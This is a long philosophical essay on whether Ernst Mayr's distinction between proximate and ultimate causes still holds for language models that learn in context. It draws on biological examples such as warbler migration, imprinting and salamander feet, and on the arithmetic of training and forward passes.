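# In-context learning and the distinction between how a mechanism works and how it came to be

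## Mayr's two kinds of cause, and the two ways a network adapts

In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and he used the example to distinguish two kinds of cause. A proximate cause is what makes an organism respond as it does now, such as day length acting on a hormone in its brain. An ultimate cause is the history, mainly natural selection, that gave the organism its present makeup. The distinction also seems to suit the neural networks behind today's language models, since one can ask how a network produces an answer and, separately, how training led it to produce answers like that. In-context learning, a network's ability to pick up a new task from the text it is given without further training, makes the distinction harder to draw because some of the adapting happens while the network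 is in use.

### The warbler

Mayr listed four causes for the warbler's departure from New Hampshire and thought them all equally legitimate. First, the warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter. Second, its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain signals from the environment; the screech owl nesting beside it lacks that constitution and stays all year. Third, the warbler's physiology responds to day length, and the bird became ready to migrate when the hours of daylight dropped below a certain level. Fourth, a mass of cold air arrived with northerly winds on 25 August, when the bird was ready to migrate, and triggered its departure.

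Mayr counted the shortening days, the cold air and the state of the warbler's body as proximate causes. He counted the lack of winter food and the bird's genetic constitution as ultimate causes, because they have a history and natural selection had built them into the system over many thousands of generations. A complete explanation includes both kinds. The cold air explains why the warbler left that night and not a week later, but the same air passed over the owl, which stayed. Explaining that difference requires the birds' genetic constitutions, which don't explain the date.

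The genetic cause is hard to classify. A warbler's present DNA seems proximate, because it partly determines how the bird's body works on the night it leaves, and only the evolution of that DNA seems ultimate. Mayr described it both ways. He put the bird's genetic disposition on the ultimate side, then a few lines later described ultimate causes as the ones responsible for the evolution of the DNA. Decades later, in *Changing ideologies*, a reminiscence from October 1997, he retold the story with a flycatcher that winters in South America and again gave the genetic program itself as the ultimate cause. The definition by evolution is clearer, and it makes the present DNA a proximate cause and the history that produced it the ultimate cause. The choice matters for networks because they have a rough counterpart to DNA.

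In the same reminiscence, Mayr held that lifeless matter has only one kind of cause, the physical kind, while living things always have both. A trained network fits neither half of that remark very well, because it is not alive but has a long history of adjustment. Mayr compared a migrating bird to a computer running a program in 1961, but computers then ran what programmers had written.

Mayr wanted the distinction mainly to end pointless arguments. In one of his examples, earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding thyroid gland to tadpoles makes their legs grow at any age, even when they are too young to live on land. Mayr saw no conflict, because the gland explains how the legs grow and life on land explains why frogs have them. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect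 in Biology Revisited*, think the distinction may now be holding biology back, but even they call Mayr undoubtedly correct about disputes of this sort. They add that other biologists had made the distinction before him, but his article made it standard.

### What kept the two apart

Mayr assigned the two kinds of cause to two kinds of biologist. A functional biologist asks "How?" and experiments on a single animal, organ or cell while holding everything else as steady as possible. An evolutionary biologist asks "Why?", in the sense of "how come?", and reconstructs a history. Mayr also described the contrast in terms of information, and this version carries over best to computers. Functional biologists study how an organism decodes the program in the DNA of the fertilized egg, while evolutionary biologists study how such programs change from one generation to the next.

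The difference in pace helped keep these subjects apart. A migration takes weeks, but selection took thousands of generations to produce the readiness to migrate, so a physiologist can treat the program as fixed during any experiment.

More important, nothing acquired in life gets back into the program. Mayr thought the inheritance of acquired characteristics becomes "quite unthinkable" once one pictures it as a transfer of information from the body to the DNA of the germ cells. He allowed that the program can be partly "open", leaving some of its content for experience to fill in. But what experience fills in stays with the individual, whose life affects later generations only through the number of offspring the individual leaves.

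Laland and colleagues draw Mayr's picture as a diagram of causes in which an animal's traits depend on its present genes and its present environment. Once both are known, information about earlier generations adds nothing to an explanation of how the traits come about. This allowed physiologists to ignore evolution, and Mayr to say that evolutionists might get by without studying development.

They also explain why migration was a convenient example. It is costly, so there must be some selective reason for it. Birds descend from flightless dinosaurs, so the starting point is fairly clear. And migration does not affect the seasons. In other cases, the behavior of living animals is itself part of the selection. Peahens choose mates by their tails, which shapes the tails, and the existing tails shape what peahens come to prefer. Much of the argument over Mayr's distinction in biology concerns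 cases like this.

### Weights and context

A neural network is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic on its input and a set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. Trinity Large, a language model that Arcee AI released in early 2026, has 400 billion weights (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*).

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Trinity Large has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and a token of English text averages a little under five characters. The context is the text or other input from which the network produces an output. A forward pass is one run from input to output with the weights held fixed. Trinity Large turns each token of the context into a list of 3,072 numbers and sends these lists through 60 layers. Each layer uses its weights to transform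 the lists, and a component called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the context and starts another pass.

Training uses forward passes too, but does something after them. It begins with random weights. The network reads real text and at each point scores the possible next tokens, and the training program measures how far those scores were from the token that actually came next. It then works out, for each weight, which small change would reduce the error, and changes all the weights at once. In its simplest form the rule is

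W_new = W_old − η · ∇L(W_old)

where W stands for all the weights, L for the average error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. Trinity Large used a more elaborate rule for the same purpose. It read 12,288 stretches of text, each 8,192 tokens long, before every single update. That is about 100 million tokens, and later in the run the figure rose to 134 million.

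This main phase, called pre-training, used 17 trillion tokens and, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, lasted 33 days on 2,048 processors. That works out to roughly 140,000 updates, or one every twenty seconds. Later rounds of training on long documents and on instructions changed the weights in the same general way.

One context is tiny compared with the text used in pre-training. Arcee AI gives the limit for Trinity Large as 512,000 tokens, which is several novels' worth of English but only about one part in 33 million of its pre-training text. The ratio is the same for a larger model with 1.6 trillion weights, for which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 33 trillion training tokens and a context of one million. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI models, puts the maximum context at 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models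 and one million for Anthropic's Claude. The version of DeepSeek's model now on offer writes about 78 tokens a second, so a paragraph takes a second or two and its longest permitted answer, 384,000 tokens, would take about 80 minutes.

A network adapts in two ways, at very different speeds. In-weights learning (IWL) stores what the network learns in its weights through training. In-context learning (ICL) improves the network's performance on a task using information in the context, without changing the weights. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) attributes this improvement to transformations of the input as it passes through the layers. That paper studies models trained on biological sequences, so ICL is not limited to human language.

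*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), which studies the type of network that most language models use, compares IWL to evolution and ICL to phenotypic plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. *The Genomic Code* (2024) starts from biology and compares evolution to training. It notes that the comparison is limited because a new network normally starts from random weights and has to learn everything from data, whereas a new animal inherits the results of evolution in its genome. Training also computes a correction for every weight, while selection acts only through differences in how many offspring animals leave.

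Mayr wrote about organisms, so applying his terms to networks is an inference from this likeness. On that inference, the weights correspond to DNA and training corresponds to evolution. The differences between his two kinds of cause then seem to hold for networks as well. Running the weights is a different process from changing them, and training takes weeks while a context lasts seconds or hours. A conversation also leaves the weights unchanged, unless someone later trains on the record of it.

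### Why the model answers 7

Suppose a user gives a model a text prompt that pairs the invented words "blick" with 7 and "dax" with 3, then asks which number goes with "blick". The model answers 7. Why did it give that answer?

"Because of its weights" is true, since with random weights, as at the start of training, the same prompt would have produced a more or less arbitrary token. "Because of its training" is also true, since training is what made the weights non-random. But if the prompt had paired "blick" with 3 and "dax" with 7, the model would have answered 3, with the same weights and the same 33 days of training. Neither reply explains why the answer is 7 in one case and 3 in the other, because only the prompt differs.

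The point is easy to see in symbols. If c is the context and f is the fixed sequence of arithmetic, then

answer = f(W, c)

"Because of its weights" refers to W, and "because of its training" refers to the process that produced W, so both explanations leave out c. In the formula, once W and c are given, how W came about makes no difference to the answer. Laland and colleagues found the same property in Mayr's picture of the organism.

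Engineers run much larger versions of this task. Sirovatka and colleagues tested Trinity Large by hiding several keys in a very long text and then asking the model for one of them. They had trained the model on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, and at that length it scored 0.994 out of 1. It still scored 0.976 at 512,000 tokens, longer than any sequence it was trained on, but only 0.42 at a million. Training gave the model the skill of looking things up, which carried over to somewhat longer texts, but the particular key could only come from the text.

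Two terms from the philosophy of science help here because neither presupposes natural selection. A constitutive explanation explains a capacity by the system's parts and how they work together. An etiological explanation explains a feature by the history that produced it. A constitutive explanation of the answer 7 would identify the parts of the network that find the earlier "blick" and bring forward the number that followed it. Researchers have found components that do roughly this, which they call induction heads. An etiological explanation of those parts would identify when in training they formed and what kind of text made them useful. Part of this history can be examined directly, unlike the warbler's, because Arcee AI also published the network as it stood after 10 trillion tokens.

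These terms are close to "proximate" and "ultimate" but not equivalent, because an etiological explanation can cover a very short history. Before the model read the prompt, nothing in it connected "blick" with 7 rather than 3, but by the time it answered, something did. An account of how that connection arose is etiological, even though no weight changed and the process took less than a second. It is hard to classify in Mayr's terms because it describes both how the system works now, which sounds proximate, and how the system acquired something it lacked before, the kind of question he left to evolutionary biologists.

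Whether this matters is disputed. On one view, the prompt is like the cold air over New Hampshire, a present circumstance acting on a system that was ready for it. The proximate cause of the answer is then the weights and the prompt together, the ultimate cause is training, and Mayr's scheme covers everything. The objection is that the cold air only set off a flight the warbler was already prepared to make, while the prompt determined what the answer would be. If the network acquired the pairing by reading it, then the run that produced the answer also supplied part of the competence behind it, and how the mechanism works can no longer be wholly separated from where it came from. A further worry concerns training itself. Every update starts from forward passes over some context, so what a network can already do with a context affects how much error is left for the update to correct. The fast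 kind of adaptation could therefore influence what the slow kind stores, much as the peahens' choices influence the peacocks' tails.

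## The view that the distinction survives

Defenders of Mayr can answer both worries in the same way. They read his distinction as one between kinds of question, and the speed of a process doesn't change which kind of question we are asking about it. We can ask how a network gets from a prompt about "blick" to the answer 7, or why a network that handles such prompts exists at all. If some learning happens between prompt and answer, it is part of the explanation of how the network works, like the day length and the hormones.

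### Learning inside the program

Mayr had to deal with learning from the start, because birds, like models that learn in context, can gain abilities they did not start with. In 1961 he gave learning, memory and regeneration as evidence that the genetic program is partly open. But he held that the program still determines the range of possible variation, including what an animal can learn, at what stage of its life, and how long the memory lasts.

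He illustrated this with two birds. A cowbird hatches in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow, and the foster parents raise it. As soon as it is independent, it seeks out other young cowbirds, although it has never seen one. A newly hatched gosling becomes "imprinted" on the first moving object it can follow, preferably one that also calls, and accepts it as its parent. The cowbird's program contains a definite image of its own kind, while the gosling's contains only the capacity to acquire one.

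Imprinting can matter as much to a young bird as anything in its genes. Ducks that had imprinted on the zoologist Konrad Lorenz tried as adults to mate with him or other people, and showed no sexual interest in ducks. A cowbird with a gosling's program would presumably grow up to court sparrows, which may explain why selection kept the cowbird's program closed.

In a 1974 essay on behavior programs, Mayr developed the contrast between closed programs, to which experience adds almost nothing, and open programs, which take in further information during the animal's life. He related this contrast to an 18th-century dispute in which Condillac stressed the power of animals to learn from experience and Reimarus replied with examples of how much useful behavior is present from birth. In Mayr's terms, each could be right about some animals and some behaviors.

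Imprinting is therefore a proximate matter, even though the gosling acquires something new. *The proximate–ultimate distinction and evolutionary developmental biology* (Scholl and Pigliucci, 2014) quotes Mayr's 1984 statement that proximate causes deal with the "decoding of the genetic programme during ontogeny and subsequent life". Ontogeny is the development of the individual, and "subsequent life" includes everything an animal learns until it dies. The ultimate question is why geese have a program that does not specify the parent's identity. Mayr's answer was that a behavior program that allows for appropriate learning gives its owner a better chance of survival than one that does not.

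Mayr never applied this to neural networks, but it extends to them easily. A model that reads "blick" next to 7 is like the gosling. Training gave it the ability to take the word's number from the context, but did not determine which number that would be. Reading the prompt is then part of the decoding, however much the model picks up from it.

This answer may be too accommodating, because if every case of learning counts as something the program left open, no observation could count against it. The idea has content only if there are limits on what the program leaves open and experiments can find them, as they have in birds. Jaynes (1956), in *Imprinting*, studied 18 newly hatched domestic chicks and found innate preferences, with some objects working better than others as cues for following. Experiments could test whether a network's weights set comparable limits on what it can learn from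 a context.

### Questions and lengths of time

Mayr meant more by "proximate" and "ultimate" than "recent" and "long ago", though he encouraged that reading by describing ultimate causes as causes that have a history. If he had meant only that, in-context learning would seriously challenge the distinction, because reading the prompt gives the answer a short history of its own.

Scholl and Pigliucci argue that Mayr's 1961 article does not support this reading. Mayr first separates functional from evolutionary biology by what each studies, and then labels their causes proximate and ultimate. Ultimate causes usually lie in the past, but selection is also acting now. Sorting causes by date also gives odd results. An embryo's growth comes before selection among its grandchildren, but that does not make the growth the more evolutionary cause. Speed does not separate them either. Bacteria can evolve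 resistance to an antibiotic within a couple of weeks, while imprinting in a duck's first days may affect it for life.

Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, draw the distinction without referring to time. Ultimate explanations concern why a behavior exists, proximate explanations concern how it works, and a proper understanding of behavior needs both.

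Defenders disagree, though, about what the "why" question means. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, thinks that biologists have conflated two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between mechanism and adaptive function. Mayr emphasized the first, while many evolutionary biologists use his terms for the second. Haig defends the questions but recommends abandoning "ultimate cause" as ambiguous and asking "how come?" about history and "what for?" about function.

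Gardner (2013), in *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design*, keeps the term "ultimate" but restricts it to function. He objects that a literal reading of Mayr lets random drift, the chance rise and fall of gene variants, count as an ultimate explanation. Scholl and Pigliucci prefer to include drift, along with selection and developmental constraints, and find out case by case which of them mattered.

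The broader reading seems more useful for networks. Training starts from random weights, so some of what a trained network does may be an accident of its starting point. On Gardner's reading, such a feature has no ultimate explanation, but an engineer who wants to know how it got there needs an explanation that includes such accidents.

Haig's version of the distinction is the hardest to defend against the challenge from in-context learning. "How come this network links 'blick' with 7?" is a fair historical question, and the answer is a line of text the network has just read. To count that answer as proximate, a defender needs more than the contrast between present and past.

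### Whether the two causes can interact

Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues criticize Mayr's scheme because, they argue, causes run in both directions between living animals and selection. But in *More on how and why* (2013), they grant that separating "how" from "why" "retains explanatory value today". Dickins and Barton, in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction* (2013), claim that the critics rely on the distinction in order to attack it, and that standard theory already covered the critics' cases. Part of their argument is that two things can interact only if they are distinct, so anyone who talks of proximate causes interacting with ultimate ones has already accepted that there are two.

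The logic is sound, but it gives a defender of the distinction little help. Two things can be distinct without every process belonging wholly to one or the other, and in-context learning seems to belong to both.

Rama (2024), in *Explanatory Domains and Reciprocal Causation*, thinks the mistake is to talk of interaction at all. When his cat climbs a lemon tree to reach the neighbor's cat and reproduce, it seems to be interacting with the tree and the other cat, not with evolution. He adopts André Ariew and Denis Walsh's view that all causes are proximate and that evolution is the statistical effect of many individual lives. Rama therefore keeps the distinction between two kinds of explanation without holding that there are two kinds of cause. He quotes Ariew's claim that evolutionary explanations would remain indispensable even to someone who knew the full causal story of every individual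 in a population. That story would leave out the pattern of which traits spread and how their average success compared.

Rama also discusses two mistakes that people make when they confuse the explanations. The "phylogeny fallacy" is using evolution to explain how a trait develops, for instance by calling the trait innate and stopping there. The "ontogeny fallacy" is using development to explain why a trait evolved. People can make similar mistakes about networks. Saying that a model was trained to find the right number does not explain how it finds it, and saying that it has a component that looks things up does not explain why it has that component.

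The statistical view of natural selection fits networks less well than it fits animals. Selection does nothing beyond individual births, matings and deaths, so one can plausibly call it a summary of them. Training, however, is a separate operation that overwrites the network's weights. The ultimate cause of a network's abilities is therefore more plainly a cause than the ultimate cause of a warbler's migration. This helps anyone who wants to keep both of Mayr's causes and not just both of his questions.

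### The lean version

Scholl and Pigliucci offer the defense that copes best with fast learning, keeping what they call a "lean version" of the distinction. It depends on the fact that a "why" question usually contains an unspoken "rather than". When an arsonist burns down one shed and the next one survives, the match explains why the first burned rather than the second. Oxygen was also a cause, but it surrounded both sheds, so it can't explain the difference.

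On this reading, proximate and ultimate causes explain different contrasts. A proximate cause explains why this bird flies south when an otherwise identical bird without the same neural mechanism does not. An ultimate cause explains why these birds fly south when a population with a different history of selection does not.

"Blick" can be treated in the same way. The model answered 7 rather than 3 because of the pairing in the prompt. It used the pairing because its lookup components were working; a copy with them switched off would have produced something arbitrary. It has those components because they helped it predict its training text; a network trained on text in which nothing ever recurs would presumably lack them. The first two contrasts hold training fixed, and the third varies it. This grouping does not depend on how long anything took, so a fast learning process cannot move an explanation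 from one group to the other.

Mayr often claimed more than this. By the 1980s he was using his distinction to argue that development has no place in evolutionary explanations. Scholl and Pigliucci trace that claim to a separate assumption, that the variation selection works on is abundant, small and without any preferred direction. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould called this isotropy. If the assumption holds, selection explains each step and development adds only detail, but if development produces only certain variants, it helps explain where evolution went.

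In an experiment published in 1985, Pere Alberch and Emily Gale treated the growing limb buds of axolotls, a kind of salamander, with colchicine, which stops cells from dividing and so leaves a smaller bud. The axolotls lost particular toe bones, and their feet came out nearly identical to the normal feet of *Hemidactylium scutatum*, a smaller salamander. The smaller species may therefore have lost those bones as a side effect of becoming small, without any selection on its toes. This evolutionary explanation depends on a fact about development, but how a limb bud of a given size forms a foot is still a different question from why one species has smaller buds than the other.

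That gives a defender of the distinction an answer to the worry about training. If what a network can already do with a context influences what training stores in its weights, then a history of the weights has to mention in-context abilities, just as a history of salamander feet has to mention limb buds. This makes the history more complicated, but it is still an answer to the ultimate question.

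The lean version of the distinction is easier to defend because it claims less, but that makes it less useful. Mayr's version let physiologists and evolutionists ignore each other's work. If variation is not isotropic, meaning equally likely in every direction, evolutionists can no longer ignore physiology. By the same reasoning, someone who studies training may have to study forward passes too.

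### History and the frozen network

A frozen network, one whose weights stay fixed while it runs, allows a sharper argument for the other half of the bargain. It is an inference from how the software works and not something these biologists and philosophers wrote. Let W be the weights, C the context, H the training history (the random starting weights, all the text and the order in which the network read it) and Y the output. Then

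P(Y | W, C, H) = P(Y | W, C)

Anyone who knows the weights W and the context C learns nothing more about the output Y from being told the history H. Philosophers say that W and C together "screen off" H from Y.

The proof is short. The scores from a forward pass depend on W and C alone. The software turns them into probabilities and, in the usual setup, draws a token with the help of a random number U. So Y = g(W, C, U), where g is a fixed procedure. The random number comes from a generator that has no connection with training. With W and C fixed, only U can still vary, and H has no route by which to affect the output. A longer answer changes nothing, because each new token joins the context and the same reasoning applies to the next one:

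P(y₁, …, yₙ | W, C, H) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | W, C, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If two training runs on entirely different text happened to end with exactly the same weights, the two networks would behave identically from then on.

It follows that one can, in principle, completely explain how an output arises without mentioning history. A constitutive explanation of the answer 7, for example, doesn't need an etiological one to complete it.

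It doesn't follow that history is irrelevant. The equation takes W as given and leaves open why the network has these weights and not others. For that one needs the probability of W given H, and there training makes an enormous difference. Take W out of the condition and history matters again for the output too:

P(Y | C, H) ≠ P(Y | C), in general

Someone who can't inspect a network's weights but knows that it trained only on French should expect French. Everyone is in nearly this position, since nobody can read 400 billion numbers and predict the network's behavior from them, so knowledge of the training is often among the best available guides to behavior. The equation describes an ideal observer who can make full use of the weights. Scholl and Pigliucci make a similar point about explanation in general, that leaving a cause out of an explanation does not mean calling it irrelevant.

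Suppose that the prompt pairs "blick" with 7 and the model gives 7 a probability of 0.98. Now suppose someone discovers that "blick" occurred a thousand times in the training text, always beside the number 3. The discovery doesn't change the 0.98, because any bias toward 3 is already in the weights that produced it. But it might explain why those weights give 0.98 and not 0.999.

This argument may seem too easy, because it applies to rocks and warblers as well and so shows nothing specific to networks. At least as physics is usually understood, if the complete present state of a rock or a warbler is known, knowing its past doesn't help predict what it will do next.

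The reply is that the equation is more informative than the truism. For a warbler, the state that screens off the past is the state of the whole body down to its molecules, in which the effects of evolution are mixed with those of last week's meals and whatever the bird learned in the nest. Nobody can separate that state into a program and the rest. In a network, W and C screen off the past, and they can be cleanly separated. W is a file produced by training, and C is text that anyone can read. An engineer can keep W and swap two numbers in C, or keep C and load weights from an earlier point in training, as Arcee AI's published intermediate version allows.

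The truism is that some present state screens off the past. The equation specifies that state, so it could be false. It would be false of a network whose weights changed during use, if W meant the weights at the end of training. It would also be false of a product that stored notes about its users outside the context, unless C included the notes.

So the argument isn't trivial, but it doesn't settle the dispute over in-context learning. Someone who thinks in-context learning breaks Mayr's distinction can fully accept the equation, because their view doesn't require training to affect the output other than through the weights. The dispute is about what happens inside the forward pass, which the equation treats as a single step.

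## The view that in-context learning breaks the distinction

Mayr's critics in biology mostly accept that "how" and "why" are separate questions. They reject the conclusion he and others drew from this, that the events of an animal's life have no place in explaining how its species evolved. Their argument might also apply to networks, if adaptation in context affects what training stores. But the claim that in-context learning breaks the distinction can mean several things, and the biology supports some of them better than others.

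### Development as part of the history

Laland and colleagues gave another reason why migration is an easy case for Mayr. A physiologist can understand it without knowing why selection favored it, and an evolutionist can understand it without knowing the physiology. They doubted that even this case is so simple. Animals can migrate without flying, so migration might be the original condition of birds after all, and learning from others seems to matter in the migration of some species.

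The peacock's tail, which peahens' choices helped to shape, is a more complicated case. A peahen's preference comes partly from inherited tendencies and partly from her experience as she develops. That experience is therefore among the causes of selection on males, so an ultimate explanation of the tail has to include something that Mayr classed as proximate. It is also unclear whether the process began with differences between tails or with a preference that some peahens picked up during their lives.

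Laland and colleagues drew the disagreement as two graphs. In Mayr's graph, let G stand for genes, E for environment, T for a trait, F for fitness (success in leaving offspring) and N for the generation. Then

G_N, E_N → T_N

T_N, E_N → F_N

G_N, F_N → G_{N+1}

The trait affects the next generation only through fitness, and the environment changes for reasons of its own. An evolutionist can treat development as a closed box with genes going in and fitness coming out. The other graph keeps these arrows and adds more. As an embryo grows, its traits change which genes are active and change its surroundings, and both changes affect the adult. The altered surroundings also carry over to the next generation, which gives a route that does not pass through the parents' fitness:

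T_N → E_{N+1} → T_{N+1}

One of their examples is earthworms, which alter the structure and chemistry of the soil they live in. That soil then affects selection on later earthworms, for instance on the organs that regulate their water balance.

In a 2003 book that Laland and colleagues quote, the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard complained that Mayr's distinction had created a new confusion, the belief that proximate causes of variation have "nothing to do with ultimate, evolutionary explanation". Scholl and Pigliucci retell her example of a goat born with paralyzed front legs, which moved by hopping on its hind legs. When it died, a dissection found changes in its body that suited two-legged movement, of the kind biologists might otherwise attribute to a long series of small, selected variations. If a population of goats had ever come to move this way, the adjustment made during life could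 have come first and the genes that stabilized it later.

Scholl and Pigliucci think Laland and colleagues' argument proves too much. Almost every trait responds to the environment to some degree, so if feedback ruled out Mayr's distinction, the distinction would almost never apply. The argument also misses important cases in which development steers evolution without feedback, such as by supplying only certain variants. These objections seem right as criticisms of using feedback to test when development matters. They are weaker against the claim that development sometimes belongs in a trait's evolutionary history, which Scholl and Pigliucci accept.

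Laland and colleagues defend roughly that claim in their 2013 paper. They object to Mayr's corollary that an ultimate hypothesis cannot invoke developmental processes. They write that it is an empirical question which arrows matter in a given case, and that for some traits one may be able to go straight from genes to fitness.

Scholars disagree about whether Mayr held the corollary. *Mayr and Tinbergen*, which compares his scheme with the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about behavior, argues that he never meant to exclude proximate causes from evolutionary explanations. That is hard to reconcile with his 1980 statement that working out the biochemistry by which the genetic program produces a body "tells us absolutely nothing" about how selection built the program. *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes*, an overview by advocates of Laland's approach, quotes this statement.

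The philosopher Brett Calcott objects instead that "how" and "why" do not cover all the questions. *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo* (Brown, 2020) illustrates this with the horse's hoof. A biologist can describe how the hoof develops and works, or why selection favored ancestors with smaller side toes, but can also describe, step by step, the changes in development that led from three toes to one. Calcott calls this a lineage explanation. It is historical but mentions neither selection nor populations, so it fits neither of Mayr's categories. The same kind of explanation should be possible for a network whose developers save copies of the weights during training, since one could describe how a component changed from copy to copy without saying why training favored the change.

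### Extending the argument to training

Applying these graphs to networks is an extension of the biologists' argument. Let W_t be the weights before update t, c_t the text that the network reads for that update, y_t its scores for the next tokens and L_t the error. Then

W_t, c_t → y_t

y_t → L_t

W_t, L_t → W_{t+1}

This looks just like Mayr's graph, with error in place of fitness. It might then seem that, in training, one can relate weights directly to error and ignore what happens in between.

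But the last line leaves something out. The training program needs more than the size of the error, because it has to work out a correction for each weight by tracing the error back through the computation that produced it. Suppose a weight w multiplies a number x that arrives from an earlier layer, and the product contributes to a sum a. Then

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · x

The correction to a weight depends on the context because x does, and it is zero where x is zero. Selection acts only through the number of offspring, so Mayr's closed box is harder to justify for training than for evolution.

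This point applies to forward passes in general, even in a network that could not learn in context. It supports Laland and colleagues' modest conclusion that how the system works is part of its history, but it doesn't show that in-context learning has any special role.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nested Learning* that a network's architecture and the procedure that trains it are fundamentally the same kind of thing, acting at different levels of one system. The architecture compresses a stream of tokens, while the training procedure compresses a stream of gradients, the corrections computed from the error. They describe pre-training as a form of in-context learning whose context is the entire training text, and they recommend designing models that don't rely on separate phases for training and use.

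If they are right, training and in-context learning are the same kind of process, but they are still two processes, and *Nested Learning* treats them as separate levels. It describes the usual language model as a combination of two extremes. Attention adapts to every new token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge stop changing when training ends. Behrouz and colleagues compare such a model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. Their unifying theory could support the claim that Mayr's distinction has broken down in current models, but their description of those models counts against it.

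### Four meanings of "collapse"

People who say the distinction breaks down in a network could be making any of four claims. Each denies a different assumption of Mayr's, and each could be false while another is true.

The **content claim** is that the network acquires the competence behind an answer during the same forward pass that produces the answer. This contradicts Mayr's assumption that running a program only decodes what is already there. In 1984 he wrote that the genotype contains everything that directs development "as instructions or potentialities". According to the content claim, some of what a network can do was not in its weights in either form.

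A poorly chosen example can make the claim look truer than it is. Suppose someone chooses the number for "blick" at random from the ten digits after training has ended. The weights can't contain information about the choice, so without the prompt the model will be right about one time in ten. If it is right 98 times in a hundred with the prompt, the information came from the prompt. But a calculator with a memory key can also store and recall a 7, and nobody credits it with a new competence. A better case would be a prompt in which "blick" turns 2 into 5 and 6 into 9, after which the model turns 11 into 14, because the model has then applied a rule to a number that was not among the examples. Even so, training probably taught the model to add three, and the examples may only have indicated which of its existing skills to use.

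Experimenters could test the content claim by giving a network examples of many rules, some that occur in its training text and some that were invented later and cannot be built from familiar ones. If examples helped only with the familiar rules, however many were given, the context would be selecting competences rather than creating them, and the content claim would be false for that network.

The **steering claim** is that adaptation in context changes what training later stores in the weights. It contradicts Mayr, who wrote in 1980 that the decoding of a program is no guide to how it was built.

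A small calculation shows how this could happen. Language models usually train on the error L = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the next token. Suppose the pairing of "blick" with 7 occurs several times in each of many training documents. A model that can't use the earlier occurrences gives 7 a probability of 0.1, for an error of 2.3. A model that looks back and copies gives it 0.98, for an error of 0.02. The push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, which is 0.9 for the first model and 0.02 for the second. At that point in the text, the push to store the pairing in the weights is therefore 45 times weaker for the model that copies. The weights don't necessarily change 45 times less, because the more elaborate training rules rescale the corrections, and the model must still predict the first occurrence in each document without help. The steering claim also leaves the direction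 of the effect open. In West-Eberhard's picture the flexible response comes first and the fixed one follows it, whereas here the flexible response might keep the fixed one from forming.

To test this, engineers could train two networks from the same random weights on the same text in the same order, but block one from using earlier tokens in this way. They would then ask both about "blick" with nothing helpful in the prompt. If both had stored the same things, apart from the usual variation between runs, the steering claim would be false for that setup. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the blocked connections probably have other functions too.

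In-context learning can steer training even when the context adds no new content. Suppose the training text always pairs "blick" with either 7 or 3, and the weights come to hold both possibilities. The context then only selects which one applies, so the network acquires no new competence. But it still predicts better than it would without the context, which reduces the error and changes the next weight update.

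The **regress claim** is that the process that explains a mechanism's origin is itself a learned mechanism with an origin. If so, causal processes can't be sorted into mechanisms and origins, because one process can be both. In the "blick" example, the link between the word and 7 comes from lookup components working on the prompt, and those components come from training. Reading the prompt is therefore an origin relative to the link and a mechanism relative to training. Scholl and Pigliucci report a similar argument about animals from Ron Amundson, a historian and philosopher of biology. He argues that genes pass from one generation to the next only through bodies, so a cause can be more or less proximate, or more or less ultimate, but not simply one or the other.

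Showing that the process at issue was not learned would refute the regress claim in that case. If engineers had built the lookup components by hand, or if a network could already look things up with its random starting weights, the explanation would reach an unlearned process after one step. A network with hand-built components could still infer a new rule from its prompt, so the content claim might be true of it even though the regress claim was false.

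In an ordinary trained model, the regress claim is probably true but does little to undermine Mayr's distinction. The claim also holds for his gosling, since imprinting explains the bird's attachment to its parent and selection explains imprinting. The regress stops soon in both cases, and in the network it stops at a training rule that people wrote. It would go further if the training rule were itself a trained network, called a learned optimizer.

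The **persistence claim** is that what a network acquires in use is written into its weights and passed to copies. This would be the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which Mayr found unthinkable in animals. It is the easiest claim to test. An engineer can compare the weights file before and after a conversation, and if the two are identical, the claim is false for that system. If they differ, the engineer can load the new file on another machine and ask about "blick" without the prompt. If the answers are no better than chance, the weights changed but the copy did not inherit the pairing.

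For models whose weights stay fixed during use, the persistence claim is plainly false, however well they learn in context. The reverse is also possible. Suppose engineers switch off a model's lookup components but run ordinary training updates on each conversation after it ends. During the conversation, the model can't give the number that goes with "blick", but by the next day it and every copy can. The persistence claim is then true, while the content and steering claims are false because the model never adapted in context.

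### Is a fast process an origin?

Defenders of Mayr can reply that this view mistakes a fast process for an origin. Something new appears in a network during a forward pass, but the same is true of almost any mechanism while it works. A meal fills an animal's stomach, and a physiologist can explain the change without appealing to the animal's evolutionary history. Training gives a network its capacity to learn in context, just as evolution gave the warbler a capacity. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* similarly compares the acquisition of in-context learning through training to the evolution of plasticity.

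One of the biologists' arguments also doesn't apply to networks. *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes* denies that selection has to come first in any evolutionary episode, arguing that organisms have been altering their environments since life began. But a network begins with random weights and can't yet do a lookup task like "blick", so there is little doubt that training came before the ability. Training and in-context learning may still affect each other afterward.

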